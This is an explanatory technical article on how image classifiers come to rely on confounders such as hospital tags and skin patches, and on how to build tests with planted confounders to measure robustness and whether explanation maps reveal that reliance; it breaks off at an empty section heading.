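# Designing interpretable image classifiers that resist confounders and reveal the ones that cause errors

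## Confounders, explanations and the two requirements

An image classifier assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes, for example "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart) or "no cardiomegaly" for a chest X-ray. Most are neural networks, which developers train on labeled images by adjusting the network's numerical weights until its outputs agree with the labels. The labels do not indicate which part of the image they refer to. If the sick patients in the training images come mostly from one hospital, and that hospital puts a tag in the corner of its films, the tag may predict the label about as well as the heart does, and the trained network may use it. If the test images come from the same hospitals, the network's accuracy on them will not reveal the problem.

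An interpretable classifier gives an explanation with each prediction, often a map of the image regions that influenced it. Its designer has two aims, and a design can achieve either one without the other. Predictions should not depend on confounders, and when a confounder still causes an error, the explanation should show it.

### Confounders and core features

A confounder, also called a spurious feature or shortcut, is an image feature that correlates with a class in the training data but is not part of what defines the class. A core feature is part of what defines the class, as an enlarged heart is for cardiomegaly. A model relies on a confounder if adding or removing it changes the model's score. This reliance is harmful if it turns correct predictions into wrong ones. A model can rely slightly on a confounder without ever misclassifying an image because of it, since a small change in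 the score may not change the predicted class.

Medical images contain many confounders. *Ensuring medical AI safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) lists rulers, hair and scanner watermarks. It also describes skin photographs in which band-aids appear mostly next to benign lesions, so models learned to associate band-aids with benign lesions. Other confounders have no outline, such as a slight shift in colour or brightness between two scanners.

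Whether a feature is a confounder depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, illustrate this with bird pictures in which waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land. The background is spurious if the task is to classify birds by their own characteristics, but it would be the relevant feature, and plumage the spurious one, if the task were to classify them by habitat. They also distinguish correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds do live near water) from those introduced by data collection, such as a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a spurious signal as one that encodes the output without a meaningful connection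 to the process that generates the data, and add that deciding which signals are spurious ultimately takes domain expertise.

The word "confounder" has a narrower meaning in causal inference, where it denotes a common cause of two variables. A hospital that admits sicker patients and also tags its films is a confounder in this sense, and the tag is only an effect of it. The two meanings can even apply to opposite features. In the bird example, Steinmann and colleagues suppose that a bird's characteristics cause both its habitat and its label. Those characteristics are then the causal confounder, even though they are the core feature for the classifier. They recommend "shortcut" for the feature that the model exploits, but much of the literature on image classifiers still uses "confounder" more loosely. *Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems* (2019)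 applies it to a variable that has no causal effect on the class label but can mislead the classifier. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives every image a "confounder label" of 1 or 0 for the presence or absence of, say, a watermark. Grouping the images by class and confounder label lets an assessor compute worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group.

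Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, coded an initial sample of 65 papers and found that researchers mostly call a correlation spurious for one of four reasons: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails on new data, a human would not use it, or it could hurt someone. Few argue from causal theory. All four objections apply to a hospital marker on a chest X-ray, but they call for different remedies. For example, a marker that predicted well in every hospital would still work on new data but would be irrelevant to the disease.

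### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation covers one prediction, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all images. For images, the usual local explanation is an attribution map, which gives each pixel or region its share in the prediction. Readers tend to generalise from these maps. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a COVID-19 dataset in which most positive X-rays carry one hospital's watermark. It points out that people who see the watermark highlighted in some maps conclude that the model is likely to focus on it in any image that contains it. A few local maps are only weak evidence for this global claim.

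Explanations also differ in where they come from. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a trained model. In an inherently interpretable model, the explanation is part of the computation that makes the prediction. Attri-Net, an inherently interpretable classifier for chest X-rays, first generates an attribution map for each disease and then makes its prediction from those maps with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. *Attri-Net* (2024) also uses a "class center" for each disease as a global explanation, where a planted tag should appear if the model relies on it.

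Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) argue in *Right for the Wrong Reason* that post hoc methods are only approximations, whereas an inherently interpretable classifier that bases its decision on a spurious signal "should by definition reveal this relationship". This is plausible for the part of the computation that can be inspected. In Attri-Net, the final weighted sum can be inspected, but a neural network produces the maps that enter it, and experiments are needed to establish whether those maps show a tag's influence at the tag's location. Sun and colleagues knew of no earlier evidence that inherently interpretable models are better at exposing spurious correlations, so they ran a test.

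An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the model computed, whether or not the result looks sensible. Since the tag produced the score, a map that highlights the tag is faithful and one that highlights the heart is not, even though a radiologist may find the heart more plausible.

### The COVID-19 radiograph study

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that detected the disease in chest radiographs with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a system to find out what it based its predictions on. As in the earlier work, they took 408 positive radiographs from a public repository that had gathered them from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the US National Institutes of Health. Because each source supplied only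 one class, any systematic difference between the sources correlated perfectly with the disease.

The networks did well on held-out images from the same two sources but lost half of their predictive performance on radiographs from a hospital system around Valencia, Spain. DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did no better, which suggests that the networks' size was not the cause. The gap also remained under a stricter labelling, which counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

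They then computed attribution maps. The maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also frequently marked laterality markers (the letters on a film that tell left from right), arrows, image edges and the shoulder region. The style of the laterality markers differed between the two sources. The maps alone couldn't show that the network relied on these markers, since a map can mark a region because of how the map is computed. The researchers confirmed the markers' effect by swapping them between a positive and a negative radiograph and measuring the change in the network's log odds of COVID-19. The log odds fell by 5.63 for the positive image, which divides the odds by about 280, and rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies them by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. The reported p-values imply that no random patch lowered the positive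 image's log odds as far, and that four raised the negative image's log odds further.

These two numbers come from a single pair of images, so they show that the network used the markers but not how much weight it gave them on average. The loss in Spain does not measure the markers' effect alone, because other differences between the sources also contributed. In another edit, moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, raised the log odds by 6.57. DenseNet-121 is an older network, but much simpler models showed the same gap, which suggests that the data was more at fault than the architecture.

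### The two requirements in a four-image example

Robustness requires predictions to stay correct when the confounder is absent, when someone adds it to an image, and when it appears with another class. Disclosure requires the explanation to show any confounder that causes an error.

A small additive model makes both concrete. Let L be 1 if an image contains a lesion and 0 if not, and let T be 1 if it carries a hospital tag and 0 if not. A patient is ill exactly when there is a lesion. A model calls the image "ill" if its score is above 0. Three models compute three different scores:

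| Image | Truth | Model A: L + 2T − 1.2 | Model B: 2L + 0.5T − 1 | Model C: 2L − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lesion, no tag | healthy | −1.2, healthy | −1, healthy | −1, healthy |
| Lesion, no tag | ill | −0.2, healthy (wrong) | 1, ill | 1, ill |
| No lesion, tag | healthy | 0.8, ill (wrong) | −0.5, healthy | −1, healthy |
| Lesion, tag | ill | 1.8, ill | 1.5, ill | 1, ill |

Suppose that in the training hospital every ill patient's image has a tag and no other image does. Then only the top and bottom rows of the table occur, and all three models classify every image correctly, so they can't be distinguished by accuracy. In a hospital without tags, model A misses every ill patient, because the lesion alone adds 1 and the total must exceed 1.2. Model A also classifies a healthy patient as ill if the image has a tag. Model B relies on the tag too, but the 0.5 that the tag adds to its score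 doesn't change the score's sign in any of the four images. Model C does not use the tag.

For models this simple, the explanation is the list of terms. On the tagged ill image, model A's list shows 1 for the lesion and 2 for the tag, which gives a doctor reason to distrust the diagnosis even though it happens to be right. The purpose of disclosure is to warn of errors that do not occur in the available test images. In model B, the same warning would draw attention to a term that changes no decision. A real classifier gives small weights to many features, and an explanation that showed them all with equal emphasis would obscure the few that cause wrong diagnoses, which is the argument for requiring disclosure only where there is harm.

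Two published tests use a similar criterion, a change in the predicted class. Sun and colleagues score an explanation only on images whose predicted class changes with the presence of the confounder. Adebayo and colleagues add the confounder to images that lack it and that the model does not already assign to the associated class, then measure the share of predictions that move to that class. They call this share the spurious score, and call a model "spurious" above 0.85 and "normal" below 0.1. On the four images, model A scores 1 and models B and C score 0. Model B would therefore count as normal even though it gives the tag half a point. A changed prediction is also not always harmful, since adding a tag to the untagged ill image corrects model A's answer.

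A stricter requirement is that the explanation show any reliance on a confounder, because whether that reliance causes harm depends on which images the model receives. Suppose L ranges from 0 to 1, with higher values for clearer lesions. Model B then calls an untagged image ill when L exceeds 0.5 and a tagged one ill when L exceeds 0.25, so the tag decides the result for values in between. If some healthy patients have old scars that register as 0.3, model B will call them ill when their images are tagged, even though its weights haven't changed. The findings of DeGrave and colleagues support the stricter requirement. Their networks exploited patient positioning, which also differed between positives and negatives in the Spanish data, so some of the accuracy that the networks kept at new hospitals may have come from confounders. An assessor who waits for errors on external data would miss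 such a confounder. The weaker requirement is a reasonable minimum for a test with known conditions, but the stricter one is safer for a model that will be used in unknown hospitals.

### When effect and display come apart

A confounder either affects the prediction or does not, and the explanation either marks it or does not. Four cases follow.

| | The explanation marks the tag | The explanation does not mark the tag |
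|---|---|---|
| The tag affects the prediction | shown and effective: disclosure | hidden and effective: concealed reliance |
| The tag has no effect | shown without effect: false alarm | absent from both: nothing to report |

Model A with a map that covers only the lungs is concealed reliance, the most dangerous of the four cases, because the explanation gives readers a reason to trust a prediction that the tag produced. Model C with a map that highlights the tag is a false alarm. It does less harm on any one image, but it can lead a developer to discard or try to fix a sound model, and readers who often see false alarms will start to ignore true ones.

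Adebayo and colleagues found both faults in post hoc methods. Attribution methods tended to indicate that models relied on a spurious signal when they did not. In a user study with 200 participants, none of the methods tested helped people detect a model's reliance on a signal they had not been told about. So whether a tag appears on a map does not establish whether the model relies on it. Distinguishing the four cases requires comparing the map with the effect of an edit to the image, such as the exchange of markers in the COVID-19 study.

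### Reporting the model or the task

The disclosure requirement assumes that an explanation should reproduce the model's mistakes, but researchers have disagreed about this. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, showed that nearly identical images can receive very different explanations. In one case, the model gave two images probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307 for the same dog breed, yet their explanation maps differed markedly. They then considered a classifier that uses both features tied to the true class and background noise that matters only for some images, and asked whether the explanation should include the noisy pixels. They concluded that it depends on the purpose. Someone debugging the model needs an exact trace from output to input, including artefacts. Someone trying to understand the phenomenon behind the data needs the stable,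 relevant aspects, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the model itself. An explanation built for stability would leave out a hospital tag that affects only some predictions but include one that affects all of them.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same division within one popular method, Shapley values. This rule from game theory divides a model's output among its features by averaging what each feature adds over all the orders in which the features could become known. The calculation needs a convention for features that are still unknown. The interventional convention breaks the link between known and unknown features, and credits only features that the model uses. The observational convention keeps the correlations found in the data, so it also credits features that are merely correlated with the ones the model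 uses. Interventional values worked far better for showing applicants how to lower a bank's estimate of their risk of default. Observational values identified more of the 40 causal genes among 1,000 in a simulated drug response.

Models A and C show why the choice between interventional and observational values matters for confounders. Suppose that half the patients at the training hospital are ill, and that lesion and tag always occur together there. On a tagged ill image, the interventional values are 0.5 for the lesion and 1 for the tag in model A, and 1 and 0 in model C. The observational values split the credit evenly, giving each feature 0.75 in model A and 0.5 in model C. They wrongly suggest that model C uses the tag, and they give no sign that the tag matters more to A than to C. Disclosure therefore requires an explanation that is true to the model, which Chen and colleagues regard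 as the best choice for most applications of explainable AI.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, object that it is not enough for an explanation to be faithful to the model. They propose the statistical association property, which says that any feature a method marks as important should be statistically associated with the target. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already proposed the same condition. Many common methods violate it because of suppressor variables, which are features that carry no information about the target but help the model remove noise from another feature. In Haufe and colleagues' simplest example, the first feature equals the target minus some noise, and the second feature is the noise. The best model adds the two and recovers the target exactly. A faithful explanation marks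 both features as important, although the second is unrelated to the target. They extend the objection to "interpretable" models such as linear ones, where a feature can likewise have a large weight without being associated with the target.

On an X-ray, the noise might be the film's exposure. If a longer exposure darkens the lesion region, a good model can estimate the exposure from the film's border and correct for it. The attribution map then highlights the border, and a reader who expects confounders will suspect that the border is one. Editing the image does not resolve this, because changing the border alone shifts the score. A real change in exposure would alter both the border and the lesion region, and their effects on the score would cancel out. The model would make worse diagnoses without access to the border.

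The objection does not count against showing the tag, because the tag is associated with illness in the training data, and the relevant association is the one model A learned from. The objection would count only if the association were measured in a test set where tags are equally common among ill and healthy people. The tag carries no information about the class in that set, but model A still uses it. Calling a marked region a confounder requires knowing that changing it changes the score, that it was associated with the class in the training data, and, from someone who understands the disease, that it is not part of what the class means.

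## Building a test with a known confounder and measuring robustness

It is hard to show after the fact that an image feature is a confounder and that a model relies on it. Test designers can avoid most of this difficulty by adding the confounder themselves. They choose how strongly it correlates with the class, know that it isn't part of what defines the class, and can measure its effect by comparing the model's outputs on each image and on a copy without it.

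### Planting the confounder

Building the test requires labeled images and a rule for editing them, which Adebayo and colleagues call a contamination function. The function takes an image and its label and returns the image with or without the confounding signal. In a task of predicting bone-age category from hand radiographs, one function pasted the hospital tag "MGH" onto the images of all patients before puberty. Others added a striped pattern or blurred the background. All three signals occupy known pixels, so an assessor can later check whether an explanation marks those pixels.

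A designer can also plant confounders that cover the whole image, which a map of regions cannot single out. In *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Besides a copyright tag, they planted a shift in brightness and a shift in colour, each of at most 24 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. If the real images come from scanners that differ in brightness, a test that contains only tags will not show whether the classifier relies on that difference.

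The designer then chooses a contamination rate p for each class, which is the share of that class's training images that carry the confounder. A tag predicts illness well if it appears on 95% of ill patients' films and 5% of healthy patients' films, but not if it appears on 95% of both. It is best to train the same model at several combinations of rates. These should range from equal rates in all classes, where the tag carries no information, to a rate of 1 in one class and 0 in the others, where the tag identifies that class perfectly in the training set. The size of the training set and the proportions of the classes should stay the same, because a drop in accuracy could otherwise come from having less data.

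The split into training, validation and test images comes before any editing, so that no photograph, and in medicine no patient, appears on both sides. The designer keeps two copies of every test image, one with the confounder and one without, and assembles three test sets from them:

- In the confounded set, the confounder has the same rates as in training. Accuracy here is what an ordinary validation would report.
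- In the balanced set, the confounder appears equally often in every class, so it no longer helps.
- In the confounder-free set, no image carries it, as in a hospital that does not tag its films.

Comparing results on the balanced and confounder-free sets helps locate the errors. If a model misses ill patients whose films lack a tag, those errors will appear in both sets, but if it calls healthy patients ill because their films have a tag, those errors will appear only in the balanced set.

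### Planted and natural confounders in existing datasets

Many researchers use a ready-made dataset instead of building their own. The most common is Waterbirds, from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs in CUB, which covers 200 species, and pasted them onto scenes from another photograph collection, Places. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. About 95% of the birds in each class appear against the matching background. The smallest of the four combinations of bird and background, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images, so the dataset suits methods that learn from a few counterexamples. Since every image is a composite, traces of cutting and pasting occur in both classes.

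*Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (2021) reports that many of the land and water backgrounds are hard to tell apart. In some "water" scenes, for example, a small pond mostly reflects the surrounding trees. The paper selected 200 clear land scenes and 300 clear water scenes and generated about 19,000 backgrounds from them by rotating, zooming and changing the brightness. If an assessor swaps an unclear water scene for a land scene, the background may barely change, and the test will then underestimate how much the model relies on it.

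Waterbirds-100 is the version of Waterbirds in which every training and validation image has the matching background. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) used it to test whether boxes drawn around the birds could direct a model's attention to them. The boxes matter because the images and labels alone do not determine whether the task is to classify birds or backgrounds. Researchers can use Waterbirds-100 to test whether such extra information helps, but not how well a method uses rare counterexamples, because the training and validation images include none.

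TravelingBirds keeps all 200 species in CUB. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) assigned each species its own randomly chosen category of scene for training and shuffled the assignment for testing, and its models did better on this test than standard networks. A model that had learned only the scenes would classify every test image correctly under the training assignment and incorrectly after the shuffle. The test of background reliance is therefore severe, but it uses only one strength of confounding, since every training image carries its class's confounder. Worst-group accuracy is impractical because 200 species on 200 kinds of scene make 40,000 groups, more than CUB has photographs, so assessors compare accuracy before and after the shuffle. The data include masks of the birds, which *AIM* (2025) uses to score where a model's explanations fall. Cropping can weaken the test by removing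 part of the confounding scene, and *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) first crops each image to the box around the bird.

Coloured patches on the original CUB photographs give finer control. The designer might paste a red square into the corner of one species' pictures, at any contamination rate. The untouched photograph serves as the confounder-free copy, and the square's exact location is known. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) notes that evaluations of explanation methods often rely on partly synthetic data of this kind, where the planted signal supplies the correct answer. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) planted decoy squares in the training images of two standard sets of small pictures, and test accuracy fell from 98.8% to 78.9% on handwritten digits and from 89.1% to 58.3% on clothing.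 Such patches are unrealistic, however. A network may learn a sharp-edged square more easily than a natural artefact, and a method that handles the square may fail on a change of scanner.

Skin images from the ISIC archive contain a natural confounder, the coloured plasters or calibration patches that appear beside some lesions. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer*, found them in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images (46%) and in none of 2,506 malignant ones. These images show how a classifier responds to an artefact from real clinics, but a natural confounder can coincide with other differences between images. Nauta and colleagues' classifier was right on 99.9% of benign test images with a patch but on only 53.7% of those without one. When they used a neural network to replace the patches with plausible skin,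 a technique called inpainting, accuracy on the same images fell to 78.8%. The patch therefore accounted for about 21 points of the 46-point difference. Much of the rest probably comes from the lesions themselves, since patches may occur more often beside lesions that are clearly benign.

The archive also lacks the group that matters most for safety, malignant lesions with a patch. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, created this group for testing by inserting patches into malignant images. Even a test with a natural confounder therefore requires inserting it into some images. A planted confounder is the better starting point because its effect can be isolated. A natural one is then needed to check that the result holds for real artefacts.

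### Accuracy by group and by test set

Suppose a chest X-ray classifier is trained on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, with a tag on 95% of the ill patients' films and 5% of the healthy patients' films. Its accuracy differs between the four groups:

| Group | Share of training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, tag | 0.475 | 0.98 |
| Ill, no tag | 0.025 | 0.60 |
| Healthy, tag | 0.025 | 0.50 |
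| Healthy, no tag | 0.475 | 0.96 |

Average accuracy is the sum of the group accuracies, each multiplied by the group's share of the test set. On the confounded set this gives 0.475 × 0.98 + 0.025 × 0.60 + 0.025 × 0.50 + 0.475 × 0.96 = 0.949. On the balanced set each group has a share of 0.25, and the average is 0.76. The confounder-free set contains only the untagged groups, in equal numbers, and the average is 0.78. The gap between the confounded and balanced sets is 0.189. Worst-group accuracy is 0.50, the same as random guessing.

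Worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy for any mixture of these groups, because an average can't be lower than its smallest component. At a hospital that tagged mostly healthy patients, reversing the training proportions, the classifier's accuracy would be 0.571. The bound does not cover a new kind of tag, or lesions that look different from those in the test.

Sagawa and colleagues found a similar pattern on Waterbirds. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, reached 60.0% accuracy in the worst group and 97.3% on average, with groups weighted by their share of the training data. Le and colleagues report 63% and 88% for the same architecture. Their average is lower, probably in large part because their test set places each class equally often on land and water. Le and colleagues define the gap as average minus worst-group accuracy. By that definition, the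 gap is 25 points in their experiment and 37 in that of Sagawa and colleagues, although the worst groups did about equally badly. A reported gap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which two accuracies it compares and how the average weights the groups.

Group accuracies also differ for reasons unrelated to the confounder. Le and colleagues separated these by testing a smaller network, ResNet-18, on the same birds against both backgrounds. They kept the size of the training set fixed and varied the share of each class that appeared on the "wrong" background:

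| Training share on the wrong background | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 98% | 84% | 83% |
| 25% | 99% | 95% | 74% | 90% |
| 5% | 99% | 78% | 46% | 91% |
| 0% | 99% | 34% | 22% | 94% |

In the top row, the background carries no information about the class and barely affects accuracy, yet waterbirds score about 14 points lower than landbirds, possibly because they are the rarer class. The worst-group accuracy of 83% in this row is therefore not due to the background. At a counterexample share of 5%, as in the original Waterbirds dataset, moving the birds to the wrong background lowers accuracy by 21 points for landbirds and 45 for waterbirds. Without any counterexamples in training, the drops are 65 and 72 points. Even then, the network classifies some birds on the wrong background correctly, so it does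 not rely on the background alone.

The size of the smallest group also determines how precise the result is. If a test set had only 56 waterbirds on land, as the training set does, an accuracy of 60% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. With the 642 in Le and colleagues' test set, the margin is about 4 points. A designer who plants the confounder can easily make large groups by adding it to as many test images as necessary.

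### The flip rate over paired images

The flip rate is the share of test images whose predicted class changes when the confounder is added or removed. It compares paired copies of the same image, so differences between easy and hard images cancel out. In a two-class task, the flip rate is at least as large as the difference in accuracy between the copies. If a fraction *a* of the images goes from right to wrong and a fraction *b* goes from wrong to right, accuracy falls by *a* − *b*, while the flip rate is *a* + *b*. If the accuracies in the X-ray example came from paired copies, the tag would change the prediction for at least 38% of ill patients and 46% of healthy ones.

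Reporting the rate separately for each class and direction of change helps because the consequences differ. When Nauta and colleagues removed patches from benign skin images, 21.1% of the predictions changed to malignant, which would mean unnecessary alarm. When they inserted patches into malignant images, 69.5% of the predictions changed to benign, which would mean missed cancers. The share of malignant images the classifier recognised fell from 0.886 to 0.191. The denominator also matters, because 69.5% of all the malignant images tested is about 78% of those the classifier had initially recognised.

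Flip rates can miss a model's reliance on a confounder. In the four-image example, the tag changed model B's score but none of its predictions. In the skin images, removing a patch raised the predicted probability of malignancy in 99.7% of the benign cases, by 0.27 on average, but changed only about a fifth of the predictions. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) therefore measures how much the predicted class's score drops when a feature disappears, and counts a drop as reliance even if the label stays the same. A full assessment reports both score changes, as the more direct measure of reliance, and flips, as the more direct measure of harm.

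### A second copy that relies on the confounder

Disclosure is hard to test on a model that does well on these measures. If the tag has no effect on the model's predictions, a faithful explanation method will leave it out, but so will a method that can't show tags, and an assessor can't tell the two apart.

The designer can fix this by training a second copy of the classifier, with the same architecture, training method and form of explanation, on data with a stronger planted confounder. The designer can strengthen it by raising the contamination rate or making the tag more conspicuous, but must then use paired images to confirm that the copy relies on the tag, because a high contamination rate doesn't guarantee it. The spurious score of Adebayo and colleagues can serve as this check. Sun and colleagues apply a similar condition to each image in their chest X-ray evaluation. On tagged images,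 the confounded copy's explanation should mark the tag and the robust model's should not. Testing both models guards against an explanation method that highlights the tag whether or not the model relies on it.

A recipe designed for robustness may resist the planted confounder even at full correlation. If it uses masks that hide the tag, the designer can plant another tag where the masks leave the image visible. Training the copy without the masks would change the recipe, so a success would be weaker evidence about the original. If the copy still doesn't rely on the confounder, the recipe has passed a demanding test of robustness, but the designer hasn't tested whether it would reveal reliance on this confounder.

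Even if an explanation method passes the test on the copy, we can only infer how it will perform on the model that will be deployed. The method may reveal a tag that decides nearly every prediction but miss one that changes only a few borderline predictions. Training copies at intermediate contamination rates shows how strongly a model must rely on the tag before the explanation reveals it.

### Errors in building and using the test

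The most damaging mistake is to use a test set that shares the training correlation. Bender and colleagues took their training and validation images from the same contaminated pool, and their classifiers reached near-perfect accuracy on both. On balanced test images, accuracy fell to as low as 50%, no better than guessing, while a classifier trained on balanced data reached 91%. Validation accuracy can also be a poor guide for choosing between versions of a model. In their experiment with images of colorectal tissue, where the strength of a stain was the confounder, validation accuracy peaked at a different point in training than accuracy on uncorrelated test images.

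Removing a patch can leave traces in the image. Nauta and colleagues found that their masks did not always cover the whole patch, and the inpainting network might then use the leftover pixels to restore it, so they enlarged the masks. They also inpainted random areas of images that had never had a patch, to test whether editing itself affected the classifier. The share of malignant lesions it recognised fell slightly, from 0.902 to 0.870. Some of the largest changes occurred where the edit covered part of a lesion, and others where it erased ruler markings, which are more common beside malignant lesions and may be a second confounder. If the designer edits the training images of only one class, the network can learn to recognise inpainted skin, which then becomes a new confounder. Nauta and colleagues saw little sign of this in their retrained classifier, and suggest adding randomly inpainted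 images to the training data if it happens.

Inserting a confounder into test images can create images unlike any the model has seen. After Nauta and colleagues inpainted all the patches in the training data and retrained the classifier, removing a patch from a benign test image almost never changed the prediction, but inserting one into a malignant image still changed 33.5% of predictions to benign. The retrained classifier had never seen a patch, so it could not have learned to associate patches with benign lesions. Hidden skin doesn't explain the changes either, because inpainting the same area had little effect. Nauta and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar object made the predictions unreliable. This is a failure of robustness, but not evidence of a learned shortcut. To measure the shortcut, an assessor should make the same insertions for a model trained without the confounder and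 use its flip rate as a baseline. The original classifier's flip rate was 69.5%, so only about half of it is clearly due to the correlation in its training data.

Wang and Lu discard flawed pairs, in which the removal fails, alters other content or leaves conspicuous artefacts. They also discard pairs in which the removal hardly changes the score, because they study how an existing influence spreads through a network. In a robustness test, this second filter would inflate the flip rate, so an assessor should judge the quality of the edits without seeing the model's predictions.

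Tuning can also make a method look more robust than it will be in use. To choose the version with the best worst-group accuracy, a developer needs validation images labelled for the confounder, and these labels don't exist for a confounder nobody has noticed. Sagawa and colleagues trained ordinary Waterbirds models in three ways. Worst-group accuracy was 60.0% with standard settings, 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights and 6.7% when training stopped early. Average accuracy was 97.3%, 95.7% and 93.8%, so a developer without confounder labels would barely notice the difference. Wang and Lu report a worst-group accuracy of 75.8% for ordinary training, averaged over two architectures, so a new method's gain also depends on which baseline it is compared with. Le and colleagues avoid the problem by not tuning for worst-group accuracy. A developer who does tune for it should give the baseline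 the same labels and the same number of attempts.

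## Measuring whether an explanation reveals the confounder

Once paired images have shown that a classifier relies on a planted tag, the assessor can check whether the classifier's explanations mark the tag. The score for this check should be high when an explanation map marks a confounder the model relies on, and low when it marks one that doesn't affect the model's predictions. Several published scores meet only the first condition, so a map that would mark the tag for any model can still score high.

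### Confounder sensitivity

Sun and colleagues rank an image's pixels by their attribution and keep the top 10%. Confounder sensitivity is the share of the confounder's pixels that fall within this top tenth:

confounder sensitivity = confounder pixels in the top 10% ÷ all confounder pixels

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels and a tag covers 200 of them. The top 10% contains 1,000 pixels. If 150 of the tag's pixels are among them, the confounder sensitivity is 150/200 = 0.75. A map of random values would have 20 of the tag's pixels in its top 10% on average, so the chance level is 0.10.

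A confounder that covers more than a tenth of the image can't reach the maximum score of 1. If a bright band covers 2,000 pixels, at most 1,000 of them fit into the top 10%, so the score can't exceed 0.5. The highest possible score for such a confounder is 0.1 divided by the share of the image it covers. Before comparing a tag with a band, an assessor should divide each score by the highest score possible for that confounder.

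Real maps are also smoother than random pixels. A map with a single compact hot spot in a random place still scores roughly 0.10 on average, but on any one image the spot will usually cover most of the tag or none of it. A high score on a few images may therefore be luck.

Attribution outside the confounder does not lower the score. Sun and colleagues designed the score this way because a model may use both the heart and the tag, in which case a map that marks both is correct.

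### Cross-correlation between paired explanations

Sun and colleagues' other score compares the explanation of an image that has the confounder with the explanation of the same image without it. If the tag changed the prediction, the explanation should change too. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the attributions of pixel i in the two maps, and ā and b̄ the averages of each map. The normalised cross-correlation (NCC) is:

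NCC = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) ÷ √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²)

It equals 1 if the maps have the same pattern and is near 0 if their patterns are unrelated. For a model that relies on the tag, a lower value is better.

Confounder sensitivity and NCC can disagree. Suppose the map of an untagged X-ray marks 1,000 heart pixels with the value 1 and everything else with 0. After someone adds the 200-pixel tag, the map marks the whole tag and 800 of the heart pixels. Confounder sensitivity is 1, but the NCC is still 0.78 because most of the map has stayed the same. If the map had instead moved from the heart to 1,000 lung pixels, the NCC would have fallen to −0.11, even though the map didn't mark the tag. A low NCC therefore shows that the explanation changed when the tag was added, but not that it marked the tag.

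The NCC helps detect maps that never change. A map that marks the lower left corner of every image would have a confounder sensitivity of 1 for a tag in that corner, but its NCC of 1 would show that it doesn't change. Neither score detects the problem with an edge detector, which marks places where brightness changes sharply and has no access to the classifier. It will mark a sharp-edged tag when one is present, and its output will change when the tag is removed.

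### Which images to score

Sun and colleagues compute both scores only on images whose prediction flips. On other images, a faithful map would lose points for leaving out a tag that had no effect on the prediction. They use at most 100 of the flipped images per evaluation, and with 100 the margin of error can be as large as 0.10 in either direction.

The restriction conflicts with their statement that a perfect explanation method should have a confounder sensitivity of 0 for a model trained without the confounder. The score includes only images whose prediction changed when the confounder was added. On those images, a faithful map should mark the confounder even if the model was trained without it, so a score above 0 for such a model is not necessarily a false alarm.

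A flipped prediction may also have gone from wrong to right. Suppose an assessor adds the tag to the untagged films of 1,000 healthy and 1,000 ill patients in the previous section's X-ray example, and the tag only pushes predictions towards "ill". Accuracy falls from 96% to 50% for the healthy patients and rises from 60% to 98% for the ill ones, so 460 predictions go from right to wrong and 380 go from wrong to right. Sun and colleagues' restriction would include all 840 images. A stricter restriction, which follows from the definition of harm, keeps only the 460 that become wrong. Results for these 460 are worth reporting separately, because the maps of ill patients can also mark an enlarged heart, and an average over both groups can hide that the maps reveal the tag poorly in one of them.

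Some harm comes from a missing tag. The same classifier misses 40% of ill patients whose films have no tag, and for many of them a tag would have changed the result. The map has no tag to mark in these images, so at best it could mark the empty corner where the tag usually is. An assessor can compute confounder sensitivity for that corner, but should keep the result separate from the scores for tagged images.

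### The chest X-ray comparison

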